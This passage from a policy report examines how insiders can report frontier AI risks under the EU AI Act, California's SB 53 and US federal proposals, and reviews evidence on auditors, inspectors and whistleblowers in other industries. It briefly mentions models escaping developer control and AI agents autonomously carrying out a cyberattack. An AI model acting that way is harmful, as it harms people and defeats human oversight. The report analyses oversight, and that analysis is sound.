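A report has to concern a breach, so an insider who thinks a practice is dangerous but legal may have no protection. Expert review could help the insider find out whether the practice is a breach before filing a report. For example, the insider could ask a European lawyer through Third Opinion under what conditions a shortened safety test would violate the AI Act.

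Documents sent to the AI Office could reveal who sent them. If the Commission moves towards a fine, the company has a right to see the evidence. The company gets redacted copies of the documents the Commission cites. Its outside lawyers and technical experts normally get the whole file unredacted, though they are not allowed to pass it on. Under the implementing regulation, people who voluntarily hand over documents agree to this access. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances if disclosure would cause too much harm, and it can keep its own correspondence out of the file. Even so, a redacted screenshot might still identify its source if only four people could have taken it.

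An insider could reduce this risk by describing a document precisely enough for the AI Office to demand it from the company. The copy in the AI Office's file would then come from the company's records.

### What an insider in California gains

Many of the people with the most relevant knowledge work in California. They can apparently use the AI Office's reporting tool, since the Commission's description of it mentions no restriction on where users live. The office can also act on their reports, because a company that offers its model in the EU must answer the office's requests wherever it keeps its records.

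Legal protection is much less certain. An employee in Paris can ask a French court to apply the French law implementing the directive, but an employee in San Francisco would have to persuade a court that European rules govern a dismissal in California. No known ruling settles whether that would work. The American exemption for trade secrets may not help either, because it refers to federal, state and local officials, not EU officials.

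The Code of Practice goes a little further by listing non-retaliation against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities as one sign of a healthy safety culture. It does not limit this to workers in Europe. But a company makes this commitment to the Commission, and a dismissed employee probably could not enforce it alone.

A Californian insider therefore has a way to influence an authority with real power over the company, but relies mostly on anonymity for protection. Anonymity will be enough for some insiders, but someone whose evidence would immediately identify them should probably talk to an American lawyer first.

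### From a report to a finding

Take again the invented insider whose company cut a safety test from two weeks to two days before releasing a model, and assume that the company offers the model in the EU. The concern could travel a long way or stop early:

1. The insider reports the cut through the tool. The AI Office may conclude that the company broke no rule, because the AI Act requires companies to evaluate such models but does not set a number of days.
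2. The AI Office raises the company's testing in a compliance dialogue. If the explanation satisfies it, or the company agrees to repeat the test, the matter ends there and the public probably never hears of it.
3. The scientific panel takes up the subject. The rules do not require the AI Office to show it the insider's report, so its members might have only the company's published safety documents to go on. They may fail to reach 31 votes, or the AI Office may close their alert.
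4. The Commission demands the test records. An incomplete answer can lead to a fine, but a vague request may get a truthful summary that leaves out the schedule.
5. The Commission evaluates the model. This can show whether the model is dangerous now, but not how long the company tested it before release. A model that passes may take the urgency out of the case, even if the company was reckless.
6. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission can then fine it or close the case. It can also settle a concern about systemic risk earlier by making the company's own promises legally binding.

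The alert and the evaluation are optional, because the AI Office can act on the insider's report and the company's records alone. Suppose each of the other four steps has an 80% chance of leading to the next or, for the last step, to a finding. The chance of a finding is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Some of the remaining 59% of cases would still end well, because the company would have repeated the test to avoid trouble.

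The insider's report is probably most useful when the Commission demands records. An official who knows a schedule changed in a particular week can ask for that week's messages and test logs. Without the report, the official might ask for "information on model testing" and receive 200 pages that never mention the change. As in an audit, a somewhat wider request would help hide the source.

A final decision could establish that the company cut the test and broke the law, but the company could challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice.

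All of this could take many months, during which the company might release another model. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding, meaning one that looks justified at first sight, that the company has broken the AI Act. An insider's documents might be enough for that, but an anonymous description alone probably would not.

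### Too few staff, or too little expertise?

Critics of the AI Office often say that it lacks the staff and expertise to supervise frontier developers. The complaint about staff numbers is fairly convincing. AFP reported in October 2026 that the office employed around 125 people, and not all of them supervise models. Benifei thinks this is nowhere near enough. Christoph described the unit responsible for models with systemic risk as small, and cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

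If 40 of the 125 officials supervised models, for example, and there were ten leading developers, each developer would get four officials. That is two fewer than the METR team at Anthropic, which Jacob Krell considered too small for an audit. The Digital Omnibus has since given the office more products to supervise. It also calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent technical staff, but leaves their funding to the EU's normal budget process.

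The complaint about expertise is weaker, because the AI Office can draw on outside experts. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and can call on the panel. It has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a contract for evaluating AI agents, and METR already advises it. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These measures don't replace permanent staff who can follow one company for years, but they mean the office need not rely on officials who have never tested a frontier model.

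The Commission may find it harder to secure independent evaluators than knowledgeable ones. The outsiders who understand AI companies best have usually worked with them, often under confidentiality agreements. METR, for example, depends on access agreements with AI companies, and the Commission would have to weigh those agreements before appointing METR's researchers to evaluate a model. A strict reading of the independence rules could exclude the people with the most recent inside knowledge of a frontier developer, while a loose reading could leave the Commission relying on evaluators who need that developer's goodwill for their next project.

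## American state laws and federal proposals

An insider in California who reports to the EU's AI Office depends mostly on anonymity, but state law protects some people who report within the United States. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the companies that train the largest AI models to publish safety rules and follow them. It also forbids them to punish employees for some reports about danger. Whether a report qualifies depends on the employee's job, what they report and whom they tell.

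### Who can report, and about what

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers and have extra duties. In January 2026, the think tank Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known developers above the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Only OpenAI counted as large (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). The list is probably longer by now.

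The strongest protection is for "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. LawAI points out that the definition could be read to cover everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. The courts may have to decide which reading applies. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary for employers, advises companies to notify all employees of their rights, although the statute requires this only for covered ones. This may be the safer choice for a company that cannot tell who is covered.

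California's AI law does not protect contractors, even though companies often hire them to test models for flaws. An earlier version of the bill included them, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection.

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also

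- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, or
- escape the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is high. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, ask whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw July's cyberattack on Hugging Face and warned the government. AI agents carried out the attack on their own, which fits the second item on the list. But the employee would also have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

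The law sets a minimum size for the harm but not a minimum probability. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and another is certain to contribute to one that kills 40. The expected number of deaths is 10 for the first model and 40 for the second. A covered employee could not report the second as a catastrophic risk, but could report the first if a 1% chance counts as "material", which the law does not define.

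California's general whistleblower statute gives employees another route. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. SB 53 made this route much more useful because it created new rules for AI companies, and employees can report violations of them. A large developer must comply with its own published safety framework and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

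The hypothetical company in the earlier example cut a safety test from two weeks to two days. If its published framework promised two weeks, any employee could report the cut as a violation. If the framework did not mention the test's length, only a covered employee could report the cut, and only as a catastrophic danger. A company that promises less can therefore limit what its staff can report. It can also change the framework later, though it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

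### Where a report can go

SB 53 protects covered employees who tell

- the state's Attorney General,
- a federal authority,
- a person with authority over them, or
- another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

Insiders need only "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, so they are still protected if they make an honest and reasonable mistake. If the company punishes them, they can sue, but they must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

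The state's own penalty for retaliation is small. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Breaking the law's publication and reporting rules can cost up to $1 million. The threat of an employee's lawsuit probably deters retaliation more than the state's penalty does.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who made a report every month, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. This should make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a complaint. But the law does not forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which is easier if only a few covered employees can use the channel. Employees can also use the channel if they report in good faith, but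 they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An employee with a sincere but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

The Attorney General can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request. LawAI argues that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. A covered employee could therefore have full protection when reporting a catastrophic danger, but the official who receives the report may be able to do little about it.

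From January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about what covered employees have reported. Until then, there will be no official figures on how insiders have used the law. The main court case so far is California's November suit against OpenAI. Because the state is the plaintiff, the case may not clarify much about employees' rights.

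### Telling an independent expert

SB 53 does not protect disclosures to independent experts, because they are not on its list of recipients. California's general whistleblower statute does not protect these disclosures either, because it covers only reports to public bodies and reports inside the company. Both laws also leave out outside auditors such as METR, which is concerning given that OpenAI dismissed its main contact for METR's investigation.

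How much this matters depends on what the insider tells the expert. Imagine two covered employees, Ruth and Owen, at the company that cut its safety test. Both worry that two days is too short to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Through Third Opinion, Ruth asks an expert under what conditions a two-day test of this kind would be inadequate. She does not mention her employer or anything confidential, so she has probably not broken her confidentiality agreement or revealed a trade secret. But SB 53 would not protect her if the company found out and fired her for asking. She might argue that the dismissal violated a clearly established public policy. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but LawAI warns that it is often hard to predict whether they will. Her main protection is that the company is unlikely to find out and would have little to complain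 about if it did.

If the expert tells Ruth that such a short test would probably miss serious dangers, and she then reports the cut to the Attorney General, that answer is some evidence that she had reasonable cause. The evidence would carry less weight if the expert stayed anonymous. Ruth would also need to keep her own copy, since AIWI deletes inactive conversations, but the copy would be a record that she asked.

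Owen probably breaks his confidentiality agreement when he sends the expert the test log. If the log contains a trade secret, the company could also sue him, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover disclosures to outside experts. He could be fired and lose the lawsuit even if the log proves that the company broke the law.

Owen would be much better protected if he sent the same log to the Attorney General. SB 53 bars the company from using a contract to prevent that report and from punishing him for it. The federal immunity covers only suspected violations, so it should also apply if he suspects one, but it may not if the short test is dangerous yet legal. The company might then threaten a trade-secret suit, although Owen could argue that the suit was illegal retaliation.

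Sending the log to the expert first could weaken Owen's protection even for his report to the Attorney General. The company could say that it fired him for the leak and would have done so even if he had not gone to the Attorney General. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, but Owen would have supplied much of that evidence by sending the log.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

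SB 53 has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that the act would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and would create an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

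New York already had a broader whistleblower law than California's. It covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the danger threatens only one person and no law has been broken. If Owen and his employer were in New York, he would not need to estimate whether 50 people might die, but he would still need to report to a recipient who qualifies under the law.

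Illinois will require annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028, according to *United States*, an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. SB 53 does not require an audit, but large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that outside evaluators did very little. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblower protection.

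### Proposals in Congress

No federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers or requires audits of frontier developers. The main proposals would strengthen different checks:

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main check it would strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | In a Senate committee since May 2025, and also proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill | Insiders' reports to authorities, which can prompt an inspection |
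| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026, with part of it introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act | Third-party audit |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, after an outline published in November | Regulatory inspection |

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two Republican and three Democratic colleagues. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths that such a danger must threaten, and no contract could waive the rights it creates.

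In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company that finds its new model can plan cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company releases the model with safeguards that its staff consider easy to get round, and misrepresents the test results. The damage would fall well short of SB 53's $1 billion threshold for danger, but the federal bill would probably protect an employee who told the government.

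The bill would not protect someone who took a concern to an independent expert. It covers reports made within the company or to federal agencies, attorneys general and Congress, and Bullock and Arnold note that it leaves out the media and watchdog groups. AIWI (2026) has proposed amendments that would extend it to everyone with access to an AI system under a written agreement. The amendments could let METR's researchers report what they saw at a company, but reports made to METR would still not be protected. AIWI also wants fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $5 million for a company with revenue of $500 million.

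Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. At the end of November, lawmakers were still negotiating what else to attach to the bill, and it is unclear whether the amendment will survive.

The Great American AI Act is a draft of nearly 270 pages by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would turn the leading state rules on transparency, auditing and retaliation into national ones, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Large developers would have to undergo third-party audits, and could face civil penalties and court orders if they failed to comply. The draft would also establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI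 models, in law and give it $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If the national whistleblower rules copied California's list of who can receive insiders' concerns, independent experts would still not be on it.

The draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. An employee could then gain a federal right but lose a state rule whose violation they might have reported. Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act, the part of the draft that contains the audits, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

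The FRONTIER Act would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI supports it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, is more sceptical. Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote warns that the industry could capture its evaluators. Anthropic's own draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That duty would give an audit a consequence that METR's voluntary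 reviews lack, though only in extreme cases.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a regulatory inspection. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. A company could not end their access by withdrawing from an agreement. The bill's sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, adds that the bill would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, while leaving states free to set stricter rules. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer, so evaluators would probably not arrive before mid-2028 even if Congress acted quickly.

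Any proposal that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. In *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Reuters took this as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, the Democrats would need votes from 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

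### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

Federal oversight currently depends mostly on voluntary cooperation by companies. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day government review, according to Obernolte and Trahan in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The administration also has a framework for testing models' cybersecurity risks but does not appear to have published it, so outsiders cannot tell what access the testers get, what would count as a failure or who would learn of one. An insider who thought a company had misled the testers would struggle to identify which requirement it had broken.

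In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary, AI companies promised in September to use external auditors. Earlier that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate that the industry's voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory independent audits.

A company can decline to submit a model or hire an auditor without breaking the law or being fined. Refusing could still be risky, because the federal government has other powers. In June, it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But a company that fears an unrelated penalty may cooperate only enough to avoid it, and still has no duty to answer an auditor's questions.

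SB 53 could make the promise to have an auditor more binding. If a large developer included the promise in its published safety framework, breaking it would violate California law and could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Any employee in the state could then report the breach with legal protection. If the promise appears only in the accord, an employee who sees the company ignore it may have no violation to report.

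### How far protection should go

The main argument for wider protection is that insiders often learn of a danger before anyone else, and before lawmakers have prohibited it. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with online file sharing, where courts took years to decide what was illegal while new services kept appearing. They also argue that protection places little burden on companies, which only have to refrain from punishing people who report lawfully. This is truer of the federal bill than of SB 53, which also requires an internal channel and regular updates. Some people who usually oppose AI regulation accept the argument. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy analyst Dean Ball reacted favourably to an early version of SB 53.

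The loss of trade secrets is a serious objection to very broad whistleblower protection. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help others reproduce it. These are good reasons not to protect every public leak, but they are much weaker reasons not to protect confidential reports to a government office that can keep secrets.

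Independent experts can promise confidentiality, but many of them work in the same small field and may later join a competitor. A law could protect disclosures to experts whom a public body had vetted, or limit protection to questions that contain no trade secrets. Even strong supporters of whistleblowers have not asked for such a law. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends protecting people who assist a whistleblower, which might include an expert, but it does not list independent experts among the recipients of protected disclosures. The law it recommends would therefore leave users of Third Opinion, a service run by Koch's organisation, unprotected when they ask a question. The paper also advises against protecting disclosures to the public, because this would be unprecedented in the United States.

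Wider protection would also bring more mistaken alarms. Under a reasonable-belief standard, employees who turn out to be wrong keep their protection, and the company and the agency bear the burden of checking. That burden is probably acceptable when the agency can check quickly. It is less clearly acceptable when the agency lacks technical staff or the power to demand records, and Ganz and Koch agree that having an agency able to act matters as much as the protection itself.

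A broader law can bring an agency more well-founded reports and yet reduce the number it confirms. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency can investigate 30 reports a year. Under a narrow law it receives 20, of which 10 are well founded, and it confirms all 10. Under a broader law it receives 100, of which 20 are well founded. If it cannot tell which reports are well founded and picks 30 at random, it will confirm only about six.

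The agency could avoid this by hiring more investigators or learning to sort the reports. Expert review could also help before anyone files a report. If half of the 80 mistaken insiders consulted an expert and decided not to report, while everyone with a well-founded concern still reported it, the agency would receive 60 reports. A random 30 of them would include about 10 well-founded ones. The benefit would disappear if the experts wrongly reassured many of the people who were right, or if the lack of legal protection kept insiders from consulting them.

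## Measured effects of auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers in other industries

Frontier AI is too new to provide much evidence of how well audits, inspections or whistleblowing work. In other industries, researchers have measured the effects of auditors on pollution and of inspectors on workplace injuries, and traced who exposed large corporate frauds. The evidence on auditors and inspectors is the strongest, because regulators sometimes chose at random which businesses to check. Whistleblowers are not chosen at random, so studies of them have to start from the cases that became public.

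### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire an outside firm to audit their pollution every year. The state's High Court introduced the system in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to enforce the legal limits. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's water and air pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

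The regulator could strike off an auditor for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. They left the old system in place for 240 of them and changed four things for the other 233:

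- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' readings in both groups. The table shows the researchers' estimates, rounded. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.

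| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Engineers' readings within the legal limit | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, a measure of false reporting | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average pollution in a final survey, compared with the engineers' average | 0.08 standard deviations above | 0.13 standard deviations below |
| Final survey readings within the legal limit | 57% | 60% |

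Under the old system, auditors seem to have invented many readings. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for the plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit.

The new system reduced false reporting by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. The drop was therefore not simply the result of better auditors joining.

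The effect on pollution was smaller and less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because they released less pollution into water. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of that difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit rose by only three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

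The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to punish the violations they revealed.

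### Does it matter who pays?

The Gujarat experiment changed four things at once, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. They are not enough to conclude that auditors should never take money from the companies they audit.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each change needed the others. If plants had still chosen their auditors, lenient firms would have attracted more work even with a central fund paying the fee. If nobody had repeated the readings, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing figures. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. When it began in the second year, the pollution reported by auditors under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. Something else may have changed at the same time, but the timing fits the bonus well.

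American accountants have a similar reason to be lenient. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found that auditors who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose that client than those who kept quiet, and found no significant evidence that they gained other clients to make up for it.

METR refuses payment from companies, but this solves only part of the problem because a company can still decide not to invite METR back. A plant in the Gujarat experiment could not choose or dismiss its auditor. Copying that arrangement would require a public body to assign evaluators to AI companies and pay the evaluators from a common fund, and a second team to repeat some of their tests. If companies were only forbidden to pay more for a favourable result, evaluators would still have an incentive to please them to win another contract.

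AI companies are much harder to understand than textile plants, so changing auditors frequently would waste a lot of effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client. Longer assignments would give auditors and clients more time to become friendly, so the repeat tests would matter more. In Gujarat, two years may have been too short to find out whether the engineers would start colluding with the auditors.

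The new system was probably worth its cost. The researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, though these figures rely on strong assumptions about how much harm pollution does.

### Safety inspections in California

Researchers cannot learn much about the effect of inspections by comparing businesses before and after an ordinary visit. Inspectors often come because of an accident, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without a visit.

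California's workplace safety regulator chose some businesses in dangerous industries to inspect at random, which made a better comparison possible. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%.

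These estimates are imprecise. The published confidence intervals (the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well) appear to use a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales, credit ratings or business survival.

The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims rather than from the logs that businesses keep for the regulator. Inspectors often make a business keep fuller records, so its log can show more injuries after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) gave the example of very large factories whose reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal regulator fined a few big plants for poor record-keeping. An AI regulator that judged its success by the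 number of reported incidents could be misled in the same way, because companies that look harder for incidents will report more of them.

Levine's comparison of the study to a clinical trial is a little too generous, because the researchers did not have the regulator's list of businesses that could have been chosen and had to build their own comparison group by matching industry, region and size. For that reason, a review in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rated the evidence of cause and effect as moderate. It also found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement.

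The same three researchers later studied a true lottery that OSHA, the federal safety regulator, had used to choose which workplaces with especially high injury rates to inspect. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, the workplaces OSHA chose had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those it did not choose. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

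Comparing workplaces chosen by the lottery with those not chosen probably understates the effect of a visit, because inspectors reached only about 80% of the first group and, within three years, also visited 24% of the second. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

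*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), which covers research from Europe and North America, found a larger effect. It combined results from several studies and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury, with a range from 3% to 43%. Many of the reviewed studies did not assign inspections at random, so inspected and uninspected workplaces may have differed in other ways. The lottery is better evidence of the effect of a single visit, which probably reduces injuries by between a few percent and 10%.

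### When inspectors choose their own targets

Inspectors with good information should be able to get better results than random inspections do. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested how much better in a second experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Those plants complied with the pollution limits only slightly more often.

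The researchers suspected that the extra inspectors were visiting the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The researchers used a model of these choices to estimate that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average inspection at the plants with extra visits cost the plant about half as much as one elsewhere, because random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters.

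The threefold advantage comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experiment's result. Inspectors also do not always know best. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. In the United States, Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using computer predictions to choose which workplaces to inspect.

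Insiders can supply some of the missing information. Suppose, with invented figures, that an authority can examine ten of 100 AI projects, and that five of the 100 have a hidden serious problem. If it picks projects at random, it will find half a problem on average and has a 58% chance of finding none. If it follows insiders' tips about ten projects and only three of the ten tips are right, it will find three problems, six times the average from random picks.

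An authority that relied only on tips would miss problems that no insider recognised or dared to report. It could keep a few random inspections to look for these, and to learn how common problems are at projects nobody had complained about.

### Who exposed corporate fraud

Dyck and colleagues studied alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and were left with 216 after removing those that involved smaller companies, had been dismissed or otherwise looked frivolous. Nearly all of the 216 ended in a settlement without an admission of guilt, so some may have involved negligence or honest mistakes rather than fraud.

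The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to determine who first revealed the fraud. Employees did in 17% of cases, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main financial regulator, in 7%. Journalists and industry-specific regulators each accounted for 13%. These shares appear to exclude frauds that companies revealed themselves.

The study credits whoever came first in each case. Many people regard Sherron Watkins as the Enron whistleblower, but the scandal was already emerging when she disclosed what she knew, so the study credits a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal. If an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the study would credit the journalist, so the true share for employees may be higher than 17%.

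Employees had an advantage because they came across evidence in their ordinary work, while an investor or lawyer had to go looking for it. Employees withheld their names in 45% of the cases they exposed. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said the company had responded by firing them, pushing them out or significantly changing their job.

Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and the successful claimants in the study received $46.7 million on average. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for other features of the industries, though they could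 not rule out every other explanation. In a summary of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) recommended offering similar rewards for exposing other corporate fraud, and said there had not been an excessive number of frivolous cases in healthcare.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave corporate whistleblowers new protection after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, but the study found no evidence that this had any effect. Over the same period, auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6% to 24%, after a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The data end in 2004, so employees had little time to learn about the protection and trust it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a law such as SB 53 will bring many insiders forward by itself.

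### Frauds that nobody found

A study of exposed frauds can identify who exposed them, but not which check stops the most fraud. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out frauds that nobody caught and frauds that someone stopped before they became public. The data also don't measure how many frauds a check deterred.

The distortion can be very large. Imagine 100 companies whose managers are tempted to commit fraud. At 60, the managers decide against it because they expect the auditor to notice. At another 20, the auditor notices early and the company quietly corrects its accounts. Employees expose five of the remaining 20 frauds, auditors expose two, and 13 stay hidden.

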